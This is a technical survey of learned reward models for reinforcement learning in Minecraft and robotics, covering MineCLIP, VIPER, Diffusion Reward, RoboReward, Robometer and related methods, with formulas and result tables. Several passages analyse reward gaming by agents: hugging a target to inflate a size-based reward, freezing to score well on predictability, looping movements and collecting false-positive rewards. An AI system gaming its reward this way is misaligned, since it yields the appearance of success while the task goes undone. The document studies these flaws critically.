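The averages over the four hunts are 10.4%, 19.9% and 35.6%. The gain from CLIP4MC is fairly convincing for the cow, pig and chicken. The gain from cleaning alone is less certain because the errors are nearly as large as the averages. Jiang and colleagues also kept whichever version of each of their own models did best in RL, which they couldn't do with the released model. All three models did about equally well on milking, shearing and fighting, where the agent doesn't have to chase a fleeing animal.

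The same experiments suggest that a model can be better at matching video with text and still give a worse reward. Jiang and colleagues trained one model on data filtered only by overall similarity and another on data also filtered by target size. The model without the size filter was slightly better at picking the right narration for a clip from about 4,000, succeeding 12.7% of the time compared with 12.4%. With its reward, agents hunting a cow succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 17.3% with the other model's. Neither gap is large, and the result for shearing sheep went the other way. The idea is still plausible, because a narration that mentions a cow matches a clip with a cow in the distance well, and if the reward is already high at that point, the agent gains little by walking over.

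### Larger on the screen, closer to done

The size rule is a designer's assumption about what progress looks like. Fan and colleagues' cow formula rewarded the agent for getting closer to the cow, and CLIP4MC reintroduces this idea through its training data. The size rule is more convenient than the formula because the agent needs only its camera picture, not the simulator's distance sensor, and one rule covers every object that MineCLIP can name. Over 5,000 steps of a cow hunt, the correlation between the cow's apparent size and the reward was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the released MineCLIP.

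The assumption suits hunting, where the agent has to get within reach of the animal. Jiang and colleagues argue that it holds even for things the agent should later keep away from, since the agent must find them first. But it fails for some tasks. In the BASALT waterfall task, the agent has to take a scenic picture, which usually means stepping back. In the house task, it has to show all the walls and the roof, which it can't do from so close that the house fills the screen.

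Some tasks have no target to measure. Before the agent digs a hole, there is no hole. Jiang and colleagues accept that the swap can't help there, and tested whether it did harm. Agents trained with CLIP4MC to dig a hole scored well above random behaviour but below agents trained with MineCLIP. (MineCLIP was the judge again, which favours its own agents.)

An agent could also exploit a rule that rewards size, for instance by walking up to a cow and standing right against it. The 100 points for a kill make this unattractive in the hunting tasks, but nothing would discourage it in a task without a success test.

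### The same reward model with three sets of results

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested MineCLIP without rewarding success or having agents imitate their best episodes. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of the released MineCLIP in three papers.

| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 11.6 | 9 |
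| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 84.1 | 31 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 73.2 | 20 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 82.7 | 11 |

Chen and colleagues warn that these numbers aren't directly comparable. They used the model's raw output instead of the DIRECT formula, trained three times and tested each agent on only five episodes. Jiang and colleagues rewarded success but left out the imitation and the penalty for jerky movement. Still, either column alone would give a reader a quite different view of MineCLIP from the other. Much of the result in this kind of experiment depends on the training method used with the reward model.

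In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents with MineCLIP's reward did worse on all four tasks than agents rewarded only for success. This suggests that the success reward contributed a good deal to the earlier results. They also gave MineCLIP pairs of images and checked whether it gave the higher score to the image closer to the goal. It did so 39% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MineCLIP was built for video, so this may not be an entirely fair test.

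Their own method uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general vision-language model from Google, to label which of two images is closer to the goal, and trains two small networks on the labels. One gives each image a score, as DIRECT does. The other compares the current image with the one 16 steps earlier and returns 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 if unclear. The reward is the average of the two outputs. Agents succeeded in 52% of cow hunts, 95% of milkings, 70% of shearings and 85% of spider fights.

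The comparison network resembles DELTA, but it can reward things that DELTA can't. In a toy task, the agent has to keep moving clockwise round a ring. Every lap ends where it began, so DELTA would give no reward for a full lap, but a network that scores each movement can keep giving reward. However, this also removes DELTA's protection against agents earning reward by going in circles. If the network wrongly scored both halves of a back-and-forth movement as progress, an agent could repeat the movement and collect reward indefinitely.

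### What Minecraft agents have learned from since

Several later agents still used MineCLIP, with added rules to limit its reward. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) rewards the agent only when MineCLIP's score reaches a new high for the episode. Like the cow formula, which uses distance instead of a learned score, it rewards only new records, so an agent can't keep collecting reward by staring. The paper also smooths the score over 50 steps, subtracts 21 and multiplies by 0.005, so a score of 25 becomes a reward of 0.02, compared with 1 for picking up the required item.

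*RL-GPT* (2024) uses DIRECT with 32 sentences alongside a hand-written distance reward based on the simulator's sensor. In fights, the distance reward follows the same record rule. For mining, where the agent has to stand next to a block for a while, it rewards the agent for staying close. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) has a language model write and revise the reward code, using the names, distances and directions of nearby objects, changes in the agent's inventory, its health and where it has been.

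Other researchers rewarded the agent more explicitly for approaching a target. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a "focal reward" that guides the agent towards the object named in the task. This reward tracked the real distance to the target better than MineCLIP did. It also gave better results for milking and shearing, and about equal results for chopping a tree. Researchers have also continued to use MineCLIP to evaluate agents. *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* (2024) reports that its agents reach higher MineCLIP values than an earlier agent, and takes this as a sign that they find the relevant objects sooner. This interpretation is suitably cautious, because MineCLIP values mostly depend on whether the target is in view.

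For long tasks, researchers have mostly gone back to rewards that count items. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to get diamonds from the 2,541 hours of play that contractors had recorded for VPT, without playing the game during training. Dreamer 4 first learns a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show after each action, and then practises inside these predictions.

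The recordings include a list of game events, such as a player mining a log or crafting a stick. Hafner and colleagues chose 20 kinds of event as tasks, with a reward of 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. No game runs during the imagined practice to record these events, so part of the network learns to predict the reward from its input. This part is also a reward model, but its labels come from the game's records, which are far more reliable than a narrator's remarks.

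Practice with this reward raised the share of hour-long episodes in which the agent made an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. The agent got a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes, and never got one without the practice. Hafner and colleagues gave it a list of 25 instructions, starting with mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks and ending with mining diamonds, so it didn't have to work out the order of the tasks. They leave discovering such intermediate goals automatically to future work. The event log has entries for placing a crafting table and opening a furnace, but none for finishing a house in the style of the village.

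## VIPER: a reward from predicting expert video

VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards) needs only silent recordings of an expert doing the task, whereas MineCLIP learned from players who described what they were doing. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict the next frame of such recordings. They then rewarded an agent when its own video continued as the network predicted. The method never uses the expert's actions, so it avoids VPT's step of guessing which keys a player pressed.

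### Scoring a video frame by frame

The network compresses each frame into a small grid of codes from a fixed list, then predicts the codes one after another, much as a language model predicts words. The probability of a frame is the product of the probabilities of its codes. Training on expert videos raises the probability of what experts do next. The researchers then freeze the network, and the agent's reward at step t is

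r = ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the agent's latest frame, and p is the probability that the network assigned to it given the agent's earlier frames. The reward is the frame's log-likelihood, which is never above zero, so the agent tries to keep it as close to zero as possible.

For example, a three-frame video might show a robot's gripper above a block, then touching it, then having pushed it onto a target. If the network assigns the second frame a probability of 0.8 given the first, and the third a probability of 0.9 given the first two, the agent's rewards are ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.9 = −0.11, which add up to −0.33. This total is the log of the probability of the whole continuation, ln(0.8 × 0.9) = ln 0.72. If the gripper instead moves away from the block (probability 0.05) and then comes back to touch it (0.3), the total is −3.00 − 1.20 = −4.20.

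VIPER adds a bonus for exploration, so the full reward is

r = ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + β × bonus

where β sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is larger in situations that are new to the agent. Without it, an agent can settle for the first fairly likely behaviour it finds. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, tested this with XIPER, an extension of VIPER. Removing the bonus helped on some simulated control tasks but did serious damage on others, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run.

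### Experts that already had a reward

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks: 15 simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing, 7 Atari games, and 6 simulated robot-arm tasks. They compared it with agents trained on the true reward and with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), in which a second network learns during training to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. They report that VIPER reached expert-level control on a wide range of the tasks without a programmed reward.

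Most of the experts in the videos were programs. The videos for the control tasks and Atari came from RL agents trained on the true reward, and those for the robot arm came from a motion planner with access to the simulator's data. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a skill from videos of another agent, but not where the videos would come from if nobody could write the reward. For a task like building a village house, people could record themselves.

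In the transfer test, the network learned from recordings of two robot arms doing various tabletop tasks, with one combination of arm and task left out. Its predictions still gave a usable reward for the missing combination. This is encouraging, but the training recordings included both arms.

Yang and colleagues tried a harder kind of transfer. VIPER still did reasonably well when they changed the agent's colour from the expert's orange to grey, but its performance collapsed when they made the agent's body thicker. Their method, XIPER, first translates the agent's picture into the expert's style, using a second network trained on random behaviour from both, and then applies VIPER's formula. It beat VIPER and two adversarial methods on most of the 11 tasks. But the translation has to be precise, since slightly worse translation ruined the agent's performance at balancing a pole.

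### Likely is not the same as good

The formula rewards an agent for being predictable, even if it achieves nothing. Suppose the expert's task takes 100 steps and the network gives each of the expert's frames a probability of 0.9. The expert's total reward is 100 × ln 0.9, or −10.5. If an agent freezes at the start, the network gives the first frozen frame a low probability, say 0.15. It may well give each of the remaining 99 frames a probability of 0.99, because the picture has stopped changing. The frozen agent's total is then −1.9 − 1.0 = −2.9, which is higher than the expert's.

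This is an argument from the formula, with invented numbers. How a real network rates a frozen agent depends on how it generalizes to a scene absent from its training videos. The exploration bonus discourages freezing, since a still picture soon stops being new, but it doesn't reward the agent for completing the task either. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, also distinguishes likelihood, which describes what is probable, from whether the robot has fulfilled the task.

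Another weakness of VIPER is that it gives too little reward to good behaviour missing from its training videos. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on expert videos from outside the training set. Averaged over seven robot tasks, the reward was much lower than for the training videos, although the behaviour was just as good. An agent that found a new and better method would presumably lose even more reward. In the BASALT house task, the organisers wanted houses that differed slightly from their neighbours, but the most typical house would get the highest reward.

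The choice of videos also determines the goal. VIPER's network takes no instruction as input, so a designer who wants the cheetah to walk instead of run needs new recordings. If the recordings show people both opening and closing the same drawer, both will be likely, and the agent can't determine from the reward which one the designer wants.

### Diffusion Reward: how sure is the model?

In Diffusion Reward, Huang and colleagues replaced VIPER's network with a video diffusion model, which generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The reward is based on how varied the model's predictions are given the agent's last two frames, rather than on how probable the agent's new frame was, as in VIPER. The predictions should vary less after expert behaviour than after unfamiliar behaviour.

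The measure of variety is the conditional entropy, and the reward is its negative:

−H = Σ p ln p

The sum covers every possible next frame. If the model gives two possible frames probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33. At 0.5 each, it is −0.69. Under VIPER, an agent that produced the less likely frame in the first case would get ln 0.1 = −2.30. Under Diffusion Reward, it gets −0.33 whichever frame it produces, and its later rewards fall only if the model becomes unsure what comes next. Diffusion Reward therefore penalizes unfamiliar solutions less, and in Huang and colleagues' test, unseen expert videos scored nearly as well as familiar ones. But the frozen agent may still score well, because its future is also easy to predict.

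A real frame has far too many possibilities to add up, so the program generates a sample and estimates the entropy from that. The full reward for most tasks was

r = 0.05 × (−H, standardised) + 0.95 × novelty + success

where success is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Novelty gets a surprisingly large weight, but giving it all the weight, or none, worked worse on the two tasks where they tested this. The exception was a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. There they set the novelty weight to zero, because dropping the pen is novel.

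The reward models learned from 20 videos for each of seven robot-arm tasks and 50 for each of three robot-hand tasks. Agents trained with Huang and colleagues' reward did 38% better than with the best competing method on the arm tasks and 35% better on the hand tasks. VIPER did worse than AMP and even than a plain novelty bonus. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of VIPER's rewards, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. With a grid of 64 codes per frame, a probability of 0.9 per code gives a reward of −6.7, and 0.95 gives −3.3. Swings of that size can make a novelty bonus too small to matter. Standardising VIPER's reward helped, but VIPER still didn't catch up.

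All the methods in this comparison received the success reward, which Huang and colleagues call crucial for complex tasks. Their experiments, like most of the MineCLIP experiments, tested a learned reward as guidance added to a correct success test. With VIPER, agents had the harder task of learning without a success test.

A later comparison gives a less flattering picture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rival method, GenReward, and their supplementary results (2026) include these average scores:

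| Task | Environment's reward only | Diffusion Reward | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 640 | 28 | 782 |
| Hopper: stand | 646 | 776 | 821 |
| Robot hand: open a door | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| Robot arm: reach | 25 | 60 | 85 |

Huang and colleagues had reported some of their clearest gains on the door task. Researchers tend to get the best results from their own method, so neither set of results is conclusive, but a reward that ranges from very helpful to disastrous needs testing on each new task.

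### Generating the goal from a sentence

GenReward lets the designer state the goal in words. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CogVideoX, a video generator pretrained on large video collections, on robot recordings. Given a picture of the scene and a sentence, the generator produces a video of the task being done. A network turns this video and the agent's own into lists of numbers, and the agent earns more reward the more closely the two match. GenReward also picks the generated frame that best fits the sentence and rewards actions that make reaching it more likely.

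On three tasks for a simulated arm, agents scored 582, 822 and 814 with GenReward, compared with 193, 398 and 154 with the simulator's dense reward. GenReward includes that dense reward in its sum, so these results again measure how much video adds to an existing reward. *TeViR* (2025) also computes a dense reward from videos generated from an instruction.

*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (2024) uses a text instruction instead of a goal video. It scores each of the agent's frames by how likely an existing image generator, without further training, would be to produce that frame from the instruction. A single frame can't show whether a robot is opening a drawer or closing it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent with this reward didn't touch the puck it was supposed to pick up.

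Video generators can also replace the simulator, but something must still supply the reward. *WorldGym* (2025) tests robot policies inside generated video and uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to judge whether the policy has completed the task.

### Comparing real motion with predicted motion

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, address the frozen agent more directly. Their network takes an instruction and the last second of video, and predicts how the scene would change over the next half second if the robot were succeeding. The reward compares this with the change that really happened. If u is the real change and v the predicted one, both as lists of numbers, the reward is

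r = m × cos(u, v) − 0.3 × (1 − m)

where cos(u, v) is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite, and m is the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger. A robot that does exactly what the network predicted earns 1. If it moves the right way but only half as far, it earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If it stands still when it should be moving, m is about 0 and it loses 0.3. Under VIPER's formula, standing still could be the best option.

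Zhang and colleagues tested the reward on 400 recordings of real robots. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 95% of the time. They then kept the same network but scored each video by how well it fitted the network's predictions, which is closer to VIPER's approach. This version scored the success higher only 46% of the time overall, and 27% on average when both attempts were at the same task, so failures usually scored higher. Of the available experiments, this comes closest to confirming the argument about predictable failure, although they did not rerun VIPER itself.

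The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because 200 of the 234 successes were demonstrations by people, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A score that only separated human demonstrations from policy runs, and was otherwise random, would get about 93%. The RL results are better evidence. In simulation, agents with no success reward learned to close a drawer and a microwave door almost every time. Agents trained the same way but with a model that estimates progress learned neither task.

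*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) uses a similar comparison to learn from video that people filmed from their own point of view. A network predicts how points in the picture will move, and the robot earns reward when objects move as predicted. Because the reward depends on the objects, the visual difference between a gripper and a hand should matter less. Starting from 10 demonstrations, a real robot learned tasks at least as well as with earlier methods.

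In *WAM-RL* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the robot's world model predicts video of what will happen next, and the robot earns reward when what happens matches the prediction. Success rose from 68% to 82% on one set of simulated tasks, but only from 19% to 22% at watering plants. Qian and colleagues tried four ways of comparing the predicted video with the real one. Comparing motion separated successes from failures best, yet training with it left success at 19%. Comparing raw pixels separated them less well, but training with it reached 21%. These differences are small, but they are another reason not to choose a reward model only by how well it separates successful videos from failed ones. The approach also assumes that the predicted future is worth bringing about.

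### Does any of this learn from ordinary internet video?

Escontrela and colleagues presented VIPER as a step towards learning from unlabelled videos on the internet, but their videos came from experts in the same simulators that the agents trained in. So did the videos used for Diffusion Reward and XIPER, apart from some recordings of real robots. *Dream2Reward* uses a wider range of videos, including many kinds of robot and people working with their hands, but these still come from demonstration collections assembled by researchers. GenReward uses internet video only indirectly, through its generator's pretraining.

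VIPER depends on expert recordings because its reward favours whatever is common in its training videos and has no separate measure of quality. Unfiltered internet video would therefore be especially awkward for it. A network trained on every Minecraft video would assign fairly high probability to unfinished houses, wandering and accidents, and would reward an agent for them.

*Viva*, a 2025 method, comes closer to using ordinary video. It learns from internet recordings, demonstrations of other tasks and even failed attempts. From these it learns a value function, which estimates how well an agent could reach a given goal from its present situation, though someone still has to specify the goal. It can use failed attempts because it doesn't reward resemblance to the videos, and failures still contain information about which situations lead to which others.

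## RoboReward: reward models for real robots

A real robot has no simulator data, so to reward it for opening a drawer, someone must either watch and score every attempt or write a rule that works from images. Such rules break easily. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) cites one that checks whether an object is in place by tracking coloured pixels in part of the image. A different tablecloth might make this rule give the wrong answer.

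Success at a robot's task is easy to define but hard to measure on every attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) say that a lack of accurate rewards severely limits RL on real robots. They trained a vision-language model to score videos of a robot's attempts against a written instruction.

### Labelling progress by the clock

A progress reward estimates how much of a task the robot has completed. A robot that stands still may score well under VIPER, but a progress reward should stop rising when the robot stops advancing the task.

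To train a model that estimates progress, researchers need videos with a label on each frame, and labelling thousands of videos by hand is slow. A common shortcut is to label each frame by the fraction of the video that has elapsed. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so frame 30 of 100 gets 0.3.

Suppose a person steers a robot arm to put a fork in a box, drops the fork halfway, picks it up again and finishes. The table shows the labels for a ten-frame recording next to invented scores that a person might give instead.

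| Frame | Event | Label t/T | A person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gripper reaches the fork | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Gripper lifts the fork | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Fork is halfway to the box | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Fork falls on the table | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | Gripper lifts the fork again | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | Fork is in the box | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The label increases while the fork is falling. It also doubles between frames 4 and 8, although the two look much the same. The recording still counts as a successful demonstration because the fork ends up in the box.

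Experts don't drop things often, so most t/T labels in their recordings are roughly right. The greater danger is that a model can learn to predict the labels well from the arm's movement and the length of the video, without using the fork's position. This works because in a successful video the arm keeps moving as time passes and the task advances. An untrained robot also keeps moving its arm as time passes, but it mostly fails.

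### Making failures out of successful videos

RoboReward doesn't label individual frames. It scores a whole attempt once, at the end, on a five-point scale:

- 1: nothing relevant to the task has changed
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet
- 4: only one minor requirement is unmet
- 5: the result meets every requirement

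Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained reward models to predict success or failure, progress as a continuous number, or progress in five levels. Policies trained with either kind of progress reward learned nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal. Learned success-or-failure rewards worked much worse, perhaps because misjudging a near miss changes the reward by its full range, but by only one level on the five-level scale. Lee and colleagues preferred five levels to a continuous number because people can apply them more consistently.

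Lee and colleagues next faced a shortage of failures. Their main source, Open X-Embodiment, is a collection of about a million demonstrations with 22 types of robot, and the episodes they took from it were all successes. A model trained only on these could learn to answer 5 every time, so they made failures out of the successful videos in two ways.

One way was to keep the video and change the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video earns a 5 for that task. It earns only partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did at least move the pepper, and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". A vision-language model described each video, and a language model used the description to write instructions that the video would satisfy only at levels 1 to 4. (*Hindsight Experience Replay* does the reverse, relabelling failed attempts as successes at some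 other goal.)

The other way was to keep the instruction and cut the video short. A clip that ends with the pepper in mid-air shows an unfinished attempt. For both kinds of failure, GPT-5 mini checked each score against the five-point scale and rejected those that didn't fit. The score of a shortened video therefore depends on what it shows rather than how much of it is left.

Lee and colleagues added videos from RoboArena, in which people had scored real attempts by robot policies, good and bad. The full dataset had 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for choosing between versions of the model, and 2,831 for testing. The test tasks did not appear in the training data, and a person checked every test example. They then fine-tuned the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba.

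The artificial failures differ from real ones because the robot in them is competent. Changing the instruction makes it appear to do the wrong task, and shortening the video makes it appear to stop early. Neither method produces physical mistakes such as a gripper slipping off a handle. The model's only examples of such mistakes came from RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot.

### How accurate the scores are

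Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If the correct scores are 5, 1 and 3 and a model predicts 4, 1 and 5, its errors are 1, 0 and 2, so its mean absolute error is 1. The table shows some of the results (lower is better).

| Model | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
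| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

A small specialised model beat the best general models of 2025, though it beat GPT-5 mini only narrowly. Both leading models had an advantage on the full test, because GPT-5 mini had helped to choose the examples and RoboReward had trained on examples from the same process. The RoboArena column is better evidence, because people scored those attempts and the failures were real. RoboReward 8B also leads there, but fine-tuning reduced its error by only 0.08 of a level.

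Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without the artificial failures. Its error on all test data rose from 0.845 to 1.450, and they conclude that a general reward model needs such examples. However, most of the test groups contain artificial failures of the same kind. On RoboArena, the model trained without them did no worse (an error of 0.797 compared with 0.806). The experiment therefore shows that a model has to be trained on artificial failures to score them correctly, but it doesn't show that this training helps it score real failures.

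Accuracy also varied widely between robots. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot, about twice its average.

### Two tasks on a real robot

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward by training a robot arm whose policy had already learned from demonstrations of many tasks. The arm had two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. In separate runs, the reward came from a person (1 for success, 0 otherwise), RoboReward 8B, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. The table shows the success rates over 20 trials.

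| Source of reward | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to score at least 86 attempts per task. RoboReward removed that work, but the robot performed worse. How much worse is hard to tell from 20 trials and one run per condition. On the drawer task, the robot succeeded 18 times with the person's rewards and 16 times with RoboReward's, a difference that could easily be luck. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task, 10 successes against 2, is more convincing.

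Gemini made mistakes that a person would rarely make. In one attempt the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave it a 5. When the robot opened the drawer, Gemini gave it a 2. It also gave a 5 to an attempt that left a monkey hanging above the towel. Asked to describe the first video in detail, Gemini reported that the fingers closed around the handle and the robot pulled. It had recognised all the objects correctly but described how such a task usually goes instead of what happened in the video.

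Both tasks are short and have an obvious end. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

### Comparing attempts instead of scoring them

A failed attempt is clearly worse than a successful attempt at the same task, even when it is hard to say whether the failure deserves 0.3 or 0.4. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to train a model on failures that nobody had scored. The model learned from over a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. It learned to predict the t/T labels for successful demonstrations, and to predict which of two videos better fulfils an instruction.

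No one had to make these comparisons by hand. In some pairs, one video was a demonstration and the other a failure at the same task. In others, the two videos showed different tasks and the instruction matched only one. The third kind paired a video with a copy that plays forward and then rewinds. If the frames before the rewind are labelled 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the next labels are 0.6 and 0.5, so the training data includes examples of falling progress.

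Robometer uses comparisons less directly than Christiano and colleagues did, because it predicts the winner with a separate output instead of from the rewards. A failed attempt without a score can affect Robometer's progress estimates only through the parts of the network that the progress and comparison outputs share.

Liang and colleagues report that Robometer ordered videos 14% better than earlier models and was 32% better at telling successes from poorer attempts. With Robometer, robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best competing method in several uses, including RL and filtering training data.

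### Reading the probability of "True"

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing vision-language model to compute rewards, without training a reward model. It shows the model the video so far and a statement that the robot completes the task, then asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word. If that probability rises from 1% to 50% during a video, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7. The method doesn't ask the model for a percentage, because open models are unreliable at writing numbers.

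On 497 successful videos, the correlation between the order of the frames and the reward was 0.94 with Qwen3-VL 8B. It was 0.32 when the same model had to write percentages, and 0.86 for Robometer. But this test can't detect the problem with t/T labels, because a reward that rose by the same amount at every frame would get a perfect 1.

Chen and colleagues therefore checked the reward in other ways. At the end of a video, it averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. They also combined the answers to several such questions into a success score and tested it on 279 attempts, 129 of them failures. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, about the same as with Robometer (93%).

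TOPReward was used to train a robot to copy demonstrations, rather than for RL, with more weight given to the moments when the reward was rising. Over six tasks with ten trials each, the robot earned 40.7 of 60 possible points, compared with 28.7 for ordinary copying.

The method is sensitive to wording and format. Adding the usual chat formatting made its results much worse. This may be why it did poorly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface requires that formatting.

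### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues first show that false positives in the reward can keep an agent from learning a task. They had a vision-language model judge whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut in place, and used its yes-or-no output as the reward. The output was often yes while the arm was still lifting the nut. An agent trained on this reward collected more and more of it but never completed the task.

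Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model as it is and improves the instruction. A person supplies 3 to 10 demonstrations and marks when the task is complete. A program then makes a clip ending at each moment of each demonstration, so that most clips show an unfinished task. A second vision-language model sees some of the first model's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it raises

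score = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. In a task with a can, the model given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007, so nearly a third of the finished clips would go unrewarded. Gumbsch and colleagues accept this because a missed success only slows learning, while a false positive teaches the wrong behaviour.

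An instruction that makes the model reject everything would score almost as high, at 1.000, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search several times and keep the best result. Each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours, and all of them happen before the robot starts learning.

The new instructions mostly describe what to look for, such as the colour of the nut or whether a mug is fully under the coffee machine. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model classifies the stick as red when it is next to the gripper. Such an instruction may stop working if the camera moves, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method can overfit the few demonstrations.

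On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, policies trained with Demo2Reward did about as well as those trained with a hand-written success rule. The experiment covered one task with three training runs, though most experiments on real robots have fewer runs.

### Stalls, drops and recoveries

By late 2026, researchers had begun to test progress models mainly on unsuccessful attempts. In *Yuheng*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an optimism bias in models trained mostly on successes, which give high and rising scores to robots that have stalled or failed. Their test has 1,101 videos, 60% of which don't end in success. When comparing two frames from the same video, Robometer was correct about which showed more progress, or whether they were about equal, 80% of the time for successful attempts and 63% for the others.

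One test video is a real version of the dropped fork example. The robot lifts the fork and reaches 70% progress, according to the human-checked labels, then drops the fork outside the box, which returns its progress to zero. After the drop, Robometer estimated progress at 71%. The estimate from Yuheng, Liu and colleagues' own model, fell from 68% to 3%.

Yuheng has an advantage over Robometer because it is also given a few pictures from one successful demonstration. The user gives each picture a progress value, and the model estimates which picture the current frame resembles. Suppose the pictures stand for 0%, 25%, 70% and 100%, and the model gives the second a probability of 0.3 and the third 0.7. The progress estimate is then 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 70% = 56.5%. When Liu and colleagues changed the value of the middle picture in a drawer-closing task from 20% to 60%, the estimate for that moment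 moved from 20.3% to 59.9%. A person still has to decide how much partial success is worth, as with the item values in the Minecraft diamond contest, but can now do so by typing a number next to a picture.

Yuheng learned from only 16,321 recordings, including failures. AI models labelled each frame according to a fixed description of the task's stages, and the labels could fall as well as rise. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on t/T labels. Its average error was 24.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the full model, but it trained only on successes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. With t/T labels, the larger of their two models did worse than the smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model learned the connection with elapsed time more thoroughly.

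General models have improved quickly at this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the same reference pictures, had an error of 12.0 points and nearly matched Yuheng on the overall score (75.5 against 75.7). RoboReward 8B, which can't use reference pictures, scored 61.3.

Many earlier models learned about setbacks from reversed video. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, object that reversed video can be physically implausible. For example, a video of a robot lifting a fork, played backwards, shows the fork being lowered carefully, not dropped. They recorded 3,156 episodes in which a robot handles parcels or medicine bottles, and marked the frames where it makes a mistake.

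The progress labels fall during a mistake, no faster than they rose before it, and then rise more steeply to catch up. Suppose a stage takes progress from 0 to 0.5 in 100 frames, or 0.005 per frame, and the robot makes a mistake from frame 40 to frame 60. The label falls from 0.2 to 0.1 during the mistake, then rises by 0.01 per frame to reach 0.5 at frame 100. A label based on time alone would have reached 0.3 at frame 60. The gradual fall is a convention, since some mistakes, such as dropping a bottle, can undo a stage in an instant.

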